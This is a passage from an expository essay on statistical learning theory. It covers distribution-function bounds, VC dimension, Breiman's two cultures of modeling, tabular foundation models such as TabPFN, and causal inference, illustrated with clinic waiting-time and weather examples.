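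The proof is short when F is continuous. We can choose 99 values of x that divide the waits into 100 groups of equal probability. With enough data, Fₙ is accurate at all 99 values. Neither curve ever falls, and F rises by only 0.01 between neighboring values, so the gap at any other x exceeds the largest gap at the chosen values by at most 0.01. A finer division makes this extra error as small as we like, so accuracy at finitely many values of x is enough to make Fₙ accurate everywhere.

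There is also a bound for a finite sample:

P(largest gap > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Vapnik credits this to Kolmogorov in his slides. But according to *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant* (Dudley, 2011), Kolmogorov found the limiting probability for large samples in 1933, and Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved the inequality in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front. Massart (1990) showed in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality* that the constant can be 2 and cannot be smaller. The result is still widely used, and Le Boudec (2026) gives a simpler proof in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*.

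Suppose the clinic wants an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Setting 2 exp(−2n × 0.05²) equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 40 / 0.005, or 737.8, so 738 waits are enough, whether their distribution is exponential, has two peaks, or has any other shape. If 12% of the recorded patients waited more than half an hour, the clinic can put the true share between 7% and 17%. The 95% confidence applies to such ranges for all lengths of wait at once. The clinic can also put the true 90th percentile between the recorded 85th and 95th percentiles.

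The bound is much less useful for rare long waits. A 5-point margin allows for 5% of patients to wait for days, so it puts no upper limit on the 99th percentile or the mean. If the exponential model were right, it could be used to estimate both from the same records.

### Why the whole measure is out of reach

An estimate can be accurate for every event of the form "the wait is at most x minutes" and still be wrong about other events. Total variation distance is a stricter test because it is the largest error over all events. If waits vary continuously, the probability that the next wait exactly equals one of the recorded waits is 0, but the empirical distribution gives this event a probability of 1. The total variation distance is therefore 1, no matter how much data is collected.

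A smoother estimate can do better for many distributions, but Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved in 1990 that none does better for all of them. For any method of estimating a distribution, there is some data-generating distribution for which the total variation distance between the estimate and the true distribution stays above 1/4 at every sample size, with probability 1 (as restated in Devroye and Györfi, 2002, *Distribution and Density Estimation*).

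We can restate their proof in terms of rain. Suppose a weather office receives daily reports from an unlimited number of stations. Some stations never get rain, and the others get rain each day with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The probability that a given station is dry tomorrow is then either 1 or 1/2, so an estimate on the wrong side of 3/4 is off by at least 1/4.

A station where rain is possible has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying dry for ten days, and the office can't tell a station that does so from one where it never rains. Such stations are rarer after a hundred days, but with an unlimited number of stations there are always some. If coin tosses had determined which stations can have rain, any method of estimation would misjudge at least one station with probability 1, however many days of data it used. So for any method, there must be particular arrangements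 of stations on which it fails. The theorem also applies to a single measurement, such as a waiting time, because the successive digits of one number can record the reports from all the stations.

The distributions in this proof typically have no density, even though no single value has positive probability. Devroye and Gyorfi show that when a density exists, a histogram converges to it in total variation, whatever its shape. The bars must get narrower as data accumulate, but slowly enough that each has plenty of observations. This result concerns the limit, and Vapnik (2000), in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, stresses that no fixed number of observations guarantees a good estimate of an arbitrary density.

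Counts with no upper limit, such as the number of patients in a day, pose a similar problem. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, point out that no error bound in total variation set in advance can hold for all such distributions, so they derive one that the statistician calculates from the sample. The clinic could find out afterwards how accurate its estimate is, but it couldn't decide beforehand how many days of records to collect.

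Vapnik's book distinguishes a strong mode of estimating a probability measure, which has to be accurate for all events at once, from a weak mode, which has to be accurate only for a chosen collection of events. If we assume nothing about the measure's form, an i.i.d. sample lets us learn some of its features to a known accuracy, including the whole distribution function, but not the probabilities of all events together. The weak mode is often enough for prediction.

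### Choosing a predictor by its record

For small samples, Vapnik advises readers to "try to avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". Suppose the weather office takes 100 measurements every evening and wants to predict rain or no rain. It could assume that the measurements before wet days follow one normal distribution and those before dry days another, estimate both, and work out the best boundary between them. That boundary has 5,150 coefficients, and computing them requires inverting estimated matrices, which can magnify small errors. A linear rule needs only about 100 coefficients. Vapnik notes that Fisher himself recommended linear rules for such problems even when they are not optimal in theory.

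The office can also skip the distributions and look for a good linear rule directly. Empirical risk minimization starts with a fixed set of predictors, calculates the average loss of each on the data, and chooses the lowest. This average,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

is the empirical risk of the predictor f, and it estimates the true risk R(f).

Some older methods also minimize empirical risk. Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, points out that least squares does this with squared error as the loss. Maximum likelihood does it with the negative log density as the loss. Learning theory adds a new guarantee, which compares the chosen predictor with the others in the set and doesn't require any of them to be right.

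A guarantee is necessary because the rule with the best record may owe it to luck. Suppose 1,000 rules each predict rain by tossing a coin. There is about a 62% chance that at least one was right on all of the last ten days, but any such rule will still be wrong on about half of future days.

Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, recount how hard it was to convince people of this in Moscow in the 1960s. Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis had a bound that got worse as the number of rules increased. Distinguished colleagues objected that a probability statement true of every rule must be true of the rule the algorithm chose. Chervonenkis answered that looking for the best rule is like going to a venereal clinic. A person met at random in Moscow is very unlikely to have syphilis, but a person met at the clinic is much more likely to have it, although the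 clinic is also in Moscow.

### A guarantee for a finite set

The bound for a finite set of predictors can be derived in a few steps if every loss lies between 0 and 1. For rain forecasts, the loss can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of being wrong.

Start with a single predictor f, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its losses on i.i.d. data are themselves i.i.d., with mean R(f). An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, which Devroye (1991), in *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation*, uses as a starting point, then gives

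P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Now take N predictors. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε for at least one f) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²).

To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

With 1,000 predictors, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is (ln 40,000) / 0.005, or about 2,120 examples. A single predictor needs 738. A million predictors need about 3,500, because the number of predictors, N, appears only inside a logarithm.

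When every empirical risk is within ε of the true risk, learning theorists speak of uniform convergence. It settles the matter of luck, because whichever predictor the data favor, its record is accurate to within ε. Let f̂ be the predictor with the lowest empirical risk and f* the one with the lowest true risk. Then

R(f̂) ≤ R̂(f̂) + ε ≤ R̂(f*) + ε ≤ R(f*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps follow from uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because f̂ makes the fewest errors on the data. Suppose the office tries 1,000 rules on 2,120 days, and the best rule is wrong on 18% of the days. With 95% confidence, that rule's true error rate is between 13% and 23%, and no rule in the set has one below 13%.

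The proof doesn't assume that any of the rules describes the weather well, so learning theorists call its guarantee agnostic. If the best of the 1,000 rules is wrong on 40% of days, the office should expect to be wrong about as often.

A stronger assumption greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first result, in 1963, was about rules that make no errors on the data. If a rule's true error rate is above κ, the probability that it gets n days in a row right is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ, so the probability that any of N such rules does so is at most N(1 − κ)ⁿ. With 1,000 rules and κ = 0.05, 194 examples are enough for 95% confidence. But the office can use this result only if one of its rules makes no errors on the data, which is unlikely for weather.

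### Infinitely many predictors

Most useful sets of predictors are infinite, so the bound for finite sets doesn't apply to them. For example, "predict rain if the pressure is below c" is a different rule for each value of c. But on a given set of days, many of these rules make the same predictions. If the pressure was different on each of 100 days, sliding c from low to high produces only 101 different patterns of predictions.

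Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this observation into a proof by comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If a rule's empirical risk is far from its true risk, its error rates on the two samples are also likely to differ. The two samples contain only 2n days, on which the rules produce a finite number of patterns, so the proof can add up probabilities over patterns instead of rules.

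The growth function m(n) is the largest number of yes/no patterns that a set of rules can produce on n points. For 100 points there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10³⁰. If the rules can produce every pattern on some set of n points, they shatter those points. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set the rules can shatter.

The pressure rules have VC dimension 1. They can label a single day either way, but given two days with different pressures, they can't predict rain for only the higher-pressure day. With two measurements, such as pressure and humidity, each evening is a point on a plane, and a linear rule draws a line and predicts rain on one side of it. Linear rules can label three points in all eight ways, as long as the points don't lie on one line, but they can't label any set of four points in all sixteen ways. If the points form a square,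 for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and for linear rules with d measurements it is d + 1.

In these examples the VC dimension increases with the number of parameters, but the two can differ greatly. Vapnik's slides give the example of rules that label x "yes" when sin(ax) is positive. These rules have only one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labels on suitably placed points. Linear rules that leave a wide empty margin around the boundary can have a VC dimension far below their number of parameters. This underlies support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin.

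The VC dimension is useful because it determines how fast m(n) can grow. If it is infinite, m(n) equals 2ⁿ for every n. If it is a finite number h, m(n) is at most the number of ways to choose h or fewer points out of n, which grows only as a power of n. For lines and 100 points, this limit is 166,751 patterns, and the true maximum is 9,902.

The dichotomy was hard to publish. Gammerman and Vovk report that Boris Gnedenko, a leading probabilist, told Vapnik and Chervonenkis that their work was not statistics. Their announcement of the result appeared in 1968 under "Cybernetics" instead of "Probability theory".

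Putting the limit on m(2n) into the proof gives the VC bound. In the version in Vapnik's book, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in a set with VC dimension h satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √{[h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / n}.

For linear rules with two measurements, an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 13,900 examples. Using the exact number of patterns lowers this to about 9,650.

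The bound is loose because it must hold for all distributions and all sets of events with the same VC dimension. The clinic's events "the wait is at most x minutes" also have VC dimension 1, and the Glivenko-Cantelli theorem is the special case of uniform convergence for these events. The general bound requires about 5,900 waits for them, but Massart's inequality requires only 738. VC bounds are therefore more useful for showing what learning depends on than for planning how much data to collect.

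A finite VC dimension is also necessary for uniform convergence to hold at a common rate for all distributions. The no-free-lunch theorems start from a related fact about unrestricted sets of predictors. Empirical risk minimization can succeed without uniform convergence in trivial cases. If one predictor has a lower loss than all the others on every possible example, the method will always choose it, even if the others' empirical risks are far from their true risks. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1989 that, outside such cases and with bounded risks, the method is consistent only if no predictor's empirical risk stays far below its true risk, including predictors the method never chooses.

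### Identifying and imitating

Vapnik's slides describe a change of aim from identifying an unknown function to imitating it. In classical statistics, the aim is to find parameters close to the true ones. In learning theory, a method can succeed without doing this, because it only has to find a predictor whose risk is close to the lowest in the set.

Suppose the clinic predicts waits from the number of people in the queue and the number of occupied chairs, and these are nearly always equal. A predictor that adds 4 minutes per person and ignores the chairs gives almost the same predictions as one that adds 4 minutes per occupied chair and ignores the people, so their risks are almost the same even though their coefficients are very different. Either is good enough to tell patients what to expect. But if the clinic removes half of its chairs, the second predictor will predict waits that are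 too short.

*Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity* argues that VC theory rules out estimating a true model from finite data but allows a good predictive model, so scientists should regard models as instruments for prediction. This goes further than the mathematics, because the impossibility results apply when nothing restricts the candidates. The clinic can estimate its whole distribution function from 738 waits, and if the exponential family is right, it can estimate the whole measure. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who published Cherkassky's comments, replied that prediction problems are only part of science, and that an approach suited to machine learning does not support a general theory of knowledge.

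### Linear prediction without a linear world

The lasso is a good example of imitation. It minimizes average squared error over linear predictors whose coefficients, ignoring signs, add up to at most a chosen limit. This limit tends to make many coefficients exactly zero. Wasserman gives an "assumption-free" guarantee for the lasso, which dates back to work from 2000 and 2004 and holds even if many inputs matter.

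We scale all the variables to lie between −1 and 1, and treat the outcome as one more variable, with a coefficient of −1. A linear predictor's error is then a weighted sum of d variables Z₁, …, Z_d, and its square is a sum of terms wⱼwₖZⱼZₖ, where the w's are the coefficients. The risk of any linear predictor therefore depends on the distribution of the data only through the averages E[ZⱼZₖ], of which there are at most d².

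Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of these averages. Adding up the probabilities, as in the finite bound, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ they are all within

t = √[2 ln(2d²/δ) / n]

of their sample values. If the coefficients, ignoring signs and including the outcome's 1, add up to at most L, the empirical risk of every permitted predictor is within L²t of its true risk. By the same chain of inequalities as before,

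R(lasso) ≤ R(best permitted linear predictor) + L² √[8 ln(2d²/δ) / n].

A finite number of averages thus controls an infinite set of predictors, and the true relationship between inputs and outcome can have any shape.

Suppose the clinic counts waits above two hours as two hours, has 1,000 variables and sets L = 2, and the best permitted predictor has a typical error (the square root of its risk) of 20 minutes. With a million records, the lasso is guaranteed with 95% confidence to have a typical error of at most 24 minutes. With 10,000 records the bound is 46 minutes, which is of little use. Doubling the number of variables increases the term added to the best predictor's risk by only about 4%. This term scales as √(log d / n), and Wasserman notes that no method can improve on that rate without further assumptions.

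The guarantee covers only predictions, so the clinic can't conclude from it that the inputs with nonzero coefficients are the ones that affect waiting times. Theorems guaranteeing that a method will find the right inputs need the fragile assumption of linearity. They also require that the inputs not be too strongly correlated, which Wasserman considers unlikely when there are many inputs.

### What the guarantees still assume

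All the bounds above assume that the data are i.i.d. and that future cases come from the same distribution. Shalizi calls this assumption "key to the whole exercise" and remarks that Vapnik doesn't discuss what to do when it fails. Suppose patients came to the clinic in families of three who all waited equally long. The 738 records would contain only 246 independent waits, and the margin of error for the distribution function would be 8.7 points instead of 5. The theorem of Glivenko and Cantelli does extend to many kinds of dependent data, but only as a statement about the limit. A sample size then requires some knowledge of how strong the dependence is. (If the data are random draws from a fixed list, a version of the VC bound holds without any distribution behind the list.)

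Mayo made a related objection to Cherkassky. To set up a prediction problem, someone has to know enough about the world to make sure the data are i.i.d., and she doubts that this knowledge can come from solving prediction problems.

The bounds also need a limit on the loss. For rain the loss is 0 or 1, but for waits the squared error can be enormous. If the clinic tells a patient 25 minutes and the patient waits ten hours, that one error adds as much loss as 3,300 errors of ten minutes. A predictor can have an excellent record because no such patient is in the data yet. Vapnik's overview states that without further information about the losses or the distribution, no bound of this kind is possible for unbounded losses. The clinic can cap the loss, as in the lasso example, but the capped loss no longer measures how bad the worst cases are. Vapnik's other solution is to assume that extreme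 losses are not too large relative to typical ones, which is a mild assumption about the distribution.

Finally, the analyst has to choose the set of predictors, and the bounds don't show which sets contain a good one. In a small set, each predictor's empirical risk is a reliable estimate of its true risk, but all the predictors may be poor. Vapnik's structural risk minimization makes the choice less arbitrary. The analyst arranges sets in order of increasing VC dimension, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, finds the best predictor in each, and chooses the one with the lowest sum of empirical risk and margin of error. With enough data, this method can use a large set without committing to it in advance. The order of the sets still reflects a judgment about which predictors are plausible.

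### How far the bounds explain large neural networks

A neural network is a predictor with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program sets by reducing the loss on examples. Large networks have more than a billion weights. Because a computer stores each weight with limited precision, the possible predictors form a finite set. If each of a billion weights takes 16 bits, the set contains 2 to the power of 16 billion predictors, and the finite bound requires about 2.2 trillion independent examples for an error of 0.05. The VC bound is no better. The VC dimension of a network typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and when it equals the number of examples, the margin in the bound is about 1.3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

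Yet such networks often predict new cases well. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of 50,000 training images with random ones, and standard networks still learned every label. These networks could do no better than chance on new images, but the same kinds of networks trained on the correct labels did much better. The set of predictors and the number of examples were the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on those two things can't explain the difference.

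A more promising kind of bound depends on the particular predictor that training finds. Vapnik's book contains an early version. Imagine sending someone the correct yes-or-no labels for n examples when they already have the inputs. One way is to send a short code that identifies a predictor, followed by a list of corrections. Let K be the length of this message in bits divided by n. If the sender and receiver agreed on the code before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ the predictor's error rate is below

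2[K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)/n].

For example, if 50,000 bits are enough to send a million labels, the error rate on new cases is below 7%. The formula doesn't include the number of predictors the code could have described.

Whether the bound is informative for a large network depends on how far the network's weights can be compressed. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to send in full, far more than a million labels. If a much shorter description gives nearly the same predictions, the bound may become informative. Random labels have no such description, so a network that has memorized them gets no guarantee. In 2025, Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that bounds like this can account for much of the behavior of large networks that had seemed to contradict learning theory, because a very flexible set of predictors is harmless if training favors the simpler ones.

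These bounds give a reason why a compressible network should predict well, but they don't explain why training finds one. The accuracy they guarantee is also usually much lower than the accuracy researchers measure on new data. Language models raise a further problem because their data isn't i.i.d. The words in a document depend on each other, so a trillion words amount to far fewer than a trillion independent examples, and people's questions need not resemble the training text.

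## Do stated data models or algorithms serve better in practice?

The guarantees of learning theory are usually too weak to show which method will predict best, so practitioners compare methods on data withheld from training. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used this test to argue that statisticians had relied too much on assumed distributions.

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, divided data analysts into two cultures. Both picture nature as a black box that turns inputs into an outcome. The data modeling culture assumes a formula for the inside of the box, with random noise and a few parameters to estimate. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to it. The algorithmic modeling culture treats the inside as unknown and looks for any function that predicts the outcome well.

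Breiman complained that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism and may be wrong about nature's. Fisher and Spanos would answer that statisticians can test the model. Breiman doubted that such tests work with many inputs. In a simulated problem with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. He thought accuracy on cases withheld from fitting was a better check.

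### Breiman's cases

Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. Breiman fitted large linear regressions with more than 450 weather variables to five years of data and tested them on the next two years. The regressions gave too many false alarms, and the project failed.

In another project, the agency wanted to determine from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. A mass spectrum records the weights of the fragments into which a compound breaks. Classical methods were hard to apply because the spectra varied in length. Breiman instead built a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. He trained it on 25,000 compounds and tested it on 5,000 others. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and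 for those without.

By 2001 Breiman preferred random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Each tree learns from a random resample of the data and considers only a random selection of inputs each time it splits the data. A forest made fewer errors than a single tree on all ten datasets Breiman reported. The gain was large for handwriting and print recognition. On one set of 5,000 letters, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4%, but on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%.

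Those results compare one algorithm with another. Breiman's main comparison with a data model used 19 measurements from each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The data model was logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of death is a weighted sum of the measurements. Breiman repeatedly withheld a random tenth of the patients and averaged the prediction errors for them.

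| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression, all 19 measurements | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression, measurement 12 only | 15.7% |
| Random forest, measurement 12 only | 14.3% |
| Random forest, all 19 measurements | 12.3% |

The random forest did best, but logistic regression did better with one measurement than with all 19. Part of its disadvantage therefore came from estimating too many coefficients from 155 patients rather than from the logistic formula. The difference between the error rates, 17.4% for logistic regression and 12.3% for the forest, amounts to only about eight patients.

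Breiman acknowledged that algorithmic theory still makes one assumption, that the data are i.i.d. draws from an unknown distribution. The mechanism that generates the data can be arbitrarily complicated, but it has to be the same for past and future cases.

### The replies

In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox disagreed with its main argument but conceded, "somewhat against the grain", that a purely empirical method is sometimes better. His examples were short-term economic forecasts and flood warnings. But people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. Cox asked how many cancers the United States would avoid if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Researchers can't test an answer by withholding some of the existing records, because none of the records come from a country that made the change.

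Breiman agreed that it is reasonable in such cases to build a model from the available data and knowledge of the subject, but he disagreed about how typical such cases are. He thought nobody could start with a formal model in many of the most interesting new problems, such as genetic studies with thousands of variables or astronomical databases with billions of objects.

Bradley Efron, a statistician at Stanford, warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favorable examples or put more effort into tuning the new method. He also thought that prediction alone is seldom enough. A post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but the doctor who studied the hepatitis patients also wanted to understand the disease.

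Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described a case that fits neither culture. He used logistic regression to predict which customers would fall behind on payments, but kept the weak inputs that textbooks advise removing. Only one of the model's 162 coefficients was statistically significant. The model still did slightly better on test data than a neural network with 2,000 weights, and it beat a smaller conventional model on new samples taken one, two and three years later.

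Hoadley's model is a parametric formula that he used as an algorithm. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, points out that Breiman had combined two things a statistician can do separately, constructing a predictor algorithmically and judging it by its predictions. Kass also objects that Breiman treated a model as a claim about how nature produced the data, a standard that few models could meet. Statisticians more often treat models as approximations and try to find the conditions under which they fail.

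Kass's example is a 1964 study of *The Federalist*, a set of political essays published under a shared pseudonym. Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace modeled how often Alexander Hamilton and James Madison used each of 165 words, and estimated the rates from 70 essays of known authorship. The model assigned all 12 disputed essays to Madison, ten decisively and two strongly. Mosteller and Wallace accepted this only after examining the effects of dependence between words and possible errors in the data, and comparing the results with those of simpler methods that did not use their distributional assumptions.

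### Early and late patients

Most of the error rates above come from randomly withheld cases. Efron (2020), in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, investigated what random selection can hide. The data were measurements of 6,033 genes in 102 men, of whom 52 had prostate cancer. Efron trained a random forest on half of the men and tested it on the other half. He did the same with gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time, each chosen to reduce the errors that remain. He then repeated the analysis, this time training on the men with the lowest ID numbers and testing on those with the highest.

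| Method | Errors with a random split | Errors with a split by ID number |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 of 51 (2%) | 12 of 51 (24%) |
| Gradient boosting | 2 of 51 (4%) | 14 of 51 (28%) |

The random split was not especially lucky, since the forest's error averaged about 3.7% over 100 such splits. Efron suspects, but could not confirm, that the ID numbers follow the order in which the men joined the study and that laboratory methods changed slightly during it.

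If the men were i.i.d., their ID numbers would carry no information, and both kinds of split would have the same expected error. The large difference is evidence that they were not i.i.d. A random split can't provide this evidence because it puts early and late men in both halves. Like the clerk's lots at the clinic, it supports conclusions only about the men on the list. Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the forest's rule to a friend concerned about prostate cancer.

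Efron used a simulation to show what went wrong. One patient arrived each day for 400 days, alternately treated and untreated. Each of 200 genes was usually uninformative but occasionally distinguished the two groups for 30 days, in a direction chosen at random. With a random split, the forest was wrong 19% of the time, because it could learn from patients who arrived around the same time as each test patient. When Efron tested it on the last 80 days, it was wrong about 45% of the time, little better than guessing.

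Data models can also lose accuracy when conditions change. Efron describes a logistic regression that predicted deaths among 812 very sick newborns at an African hospital. Its error rate was 20% on babies withheld from the fitting and 22% on babies from the following year. The increase was much smaller than in the prostate data, and Efron conjectures that algorithms that combine many weak clues are more likely to rely on short-lived patterns. But the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this, and Hoadley's model, which also combined many weak clues, still worked after three years.

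Cross-validation, which withholds each part of the data in turn, relies on the same assumption as a random split. Kass considers it appropriate in many business and technological settings but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where researchers want results that hold in new circumstances. The clinic can make its test more realistic by training on data from January to October and testing on data from November and December. This still assumes that next year will differ from this year no more than November differed from October, but that is more plausible than assuming no change at all.

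### Predicting from tables in 2025 and 2026

Hollmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that gradient boosting was the leading method for data in tables for about 20 years. Their rival method, TabPFN, is a neural network that learns from artificial tables before it is used on real ones.

To create each artificial table, a program chooses the table's size and draws a random graph that determines which variables depend on which others. It then assigns a function to each link, feeds random noise into the graph, and calculates all the values. One variable becomes the outcome. The network receives the table with some outcomes hidden, and training adjusts its weights so that it predicts them well. A user later gives the network a table of real records and some new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases without further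 changes to its weights.

The best possible strategy in this training is a Bayesian calculation. If g stands for a way of generating tables and D for the records in the table, the ideal prediction for a new case with inputs x is

P(y | x, D) = Σ P(g | D) P(y | x, g),

where the sum is over all the ways in which the program can generate a table. Each one counts in proportion to its probability given the records. The network learns to approximate the result without calculating the sum.

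In the earlier example of wet and dry months, suppose the program produces equal numbers of months with a 0.9 chance of rain each day and months with a 0.1 chance. After a wet first day, 82% of second days in the artificial data are wet, so a well-trained network would learn to forecast an 82% chance of rain.

The newest version of TabPFN with a published report from its developer, Prior Labs, can handle up to a million rows. The report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), tests it on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. The model beat each of three leading boosting programs, CatBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost, in about 80% of comparisons, even though those programs had been extensively tuned.

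Other researchers have found similar advantages. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets at predicting which borrowers would default, and on 6 of 7 at predicting the size of losses. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost over 49 datasets. Kumo-Tabular, a strong new competitor to TabPFN, won about 95% of its comparisons without tuning on a TabArena leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026).

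Hospital data are an exception. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with XGBoost on eight medical datasets. TabPFN-3 did better on the diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer datasets but worse on two large collections of intensive care records, scoring 0.792 to XGBoost's 0.819 on one and 0.759 to 0.792 on the other. Boosted trees are no longer the best method for most tables, but they remain worth trying.

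These results also depend on the kind of test. TabArena is a leaderboard for "iid tabular data", according to its full name as cited in *Beyond IID* (2026), so a high rank shows that a method predicts well when new cases resemble old ones. Prior Labs says that in practice models more commonly have to predict later data from earlier data. In its tests of this kind on four large datasets, TabPFN-3 did better than boosted trees tuned for eight hours. That is encouraging, but the other results rest on many more datasets.

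### Has the assumed generator come back?

TabPFN is an algorithm in Breiman's sense, since its users state no formula for their data and judge it by its predictions. But its designers chose a family of data-generating processes, and the predictions depend on that choice.

Suppose that, in the example of wet and dry months, a real month has 18 wet days out of 30. The exact calculation, which allows only a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of rain, gives a probability of almost 1 that the month is of the wet kind and forecasts a 90% chance of rain for the next day. If the program had drawn the chance of rain uniformly between 0 and 1, the forecast would be 59%. The 90% forecast is another result of misspecification, which a broader family reduces.

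TabPFN's family is far broader than either of these, but it still has limits. An earlier version, TabPFN-2.5, predicted poorly when outcomes oscillated rapidly. Prior Labs improved on this in TabPFN-3 by adding better oscillating functions to the program that creates the tables. The new program also generates tables whose rows depend on time and tables whose test cases differ systematically from the training cases. The designers now make assumptions about how the future may differ from the past, a possibility that the i.i.d. theory Breiman described left out.

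People therefore assume generators again to build the predictor, but not to check or interpret it. TabPFN's output doesn't identify which graph produced the clinic's waits, and nobody has to believe that any of its graphs did. This resembles Wasserman's weak modeling. The benefit resembles that of Fisher's approach, because assumptions about the generator add information that a small table lacks, much as the exponential assumption let the clinic estimate long waits from fewer patients.

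### Explaining outcomes and changing them

Prediction is easier than estimation, so accurate prediction is a weaker achievement than it may seem. Efron gives the example of 25 independent observations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The sample median has an expected squared error 57% larger than that of the sample average when both are used to estimate the distribution's mean. When they are used to predict the next observation, the median's expected squared error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from the variation of that observation, which no method can remove. Fisher's efficient estimates therefore make little difference when predicting one more case, although they are valuable for estimating a parameter.

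Prediction also leaves open which inputs matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. With 30 possible inputs, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression, and many of these regressions usually have errors within 1% of the best. Each gives a different account of what matters. Algorithms have the same problem. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. (Equally accurate models can also disagree about an individual patient.)

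Breiman still thought that the more accurate model gives more reliable information about the mechanism. In the hepatitis data, he measured each input's importance by shuffling its values among patients and seeing how much the forest's errors increased. This singled out inputs 12 and 17, which logistic regression had not ranked highly. The two were closely correlated, so either could replace the other. That explained why no input was chosen consistently in an earlier analysis that repeatedly selected inputs from resampled data.

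The genes that a random forest uses can be a poor guide to which genes are involved in a disease, even when its predictions are nearly perfect on a random split. In the prostate data, Efron's forest used 348 of the 6,033 genes. He removed them and trained a new forest, which used 364 other genes and made no errors on the test set. After he removed those as well, a third forest made only one error.

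A data model is often better for explanation because it estimates a specific quantity with a margin of error, and researchers can check whether the estimate holds up in new data. When Efron refitted the newborn model to the second year's 246 babies, the new coefficients correlated 0.79 with the old ones. But this advantage depends on the model being adequate, and a stable coefficient may not represent a cause.

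Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, argues that Breiman's two cultures both describe data. One produces descriptions that people can interpret, and perhaps read as causal, while the other does not. Neither by itself represents what would happen if someone intervened. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the distribution of the outcome among cases where x was observed, and P(y | do(x)) for its distribution if someone set x.

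Suppose the clinic sometimes calls in an extra nurse. Half of its mornings are busy, and the nurse works on 90% of busy mornings and 10% of quiet ones. The average waits are as follows.

| | Without the nurse | With the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Busy mornings | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Quiet mornings | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| All recorded mornings | 18.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |

A predictor whose only input is whether the nurse is present should forecast longer waits when she is, and its forecasts will be right. But if the clinic concluded that she causes delays and sent her home, waits would get longer, because her presence shortens them by an average of 10 minutes (15 on busy mornings and 5 on quiet ones).

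To find this effect, the clinic has to know that busy mornings influence both the nurse's schedule and the waits, and that nothing else influences both. No test of predictive accuracy can establish that. Once the clinic has good reason to believe it, Pearl is content to let a black-box algorithm predict the waits with and without the nurse for each kind of morning. The clinic could also choose at random which mornings to call the nurse in, and compare the average waits directly.

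## What can be guaranteed when only the order of the data is assumed not to matter?

If the clinic draws lots to decide which mornings get the extra nurse, it can test whether she affects the waits without assuming any distribution for them. Fisher explained his method in 1935 with an experiment on tea. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), a reprint of that text, describes a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first.

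### Eight cups of tea

The experimenter prepares eight cups, four with the milk poured first and four with the tea poured first, and randomizes their order with cards, dice or a table of random numbers. The woman knows there are four of each kind and has to pick out the four with the milk poured first.

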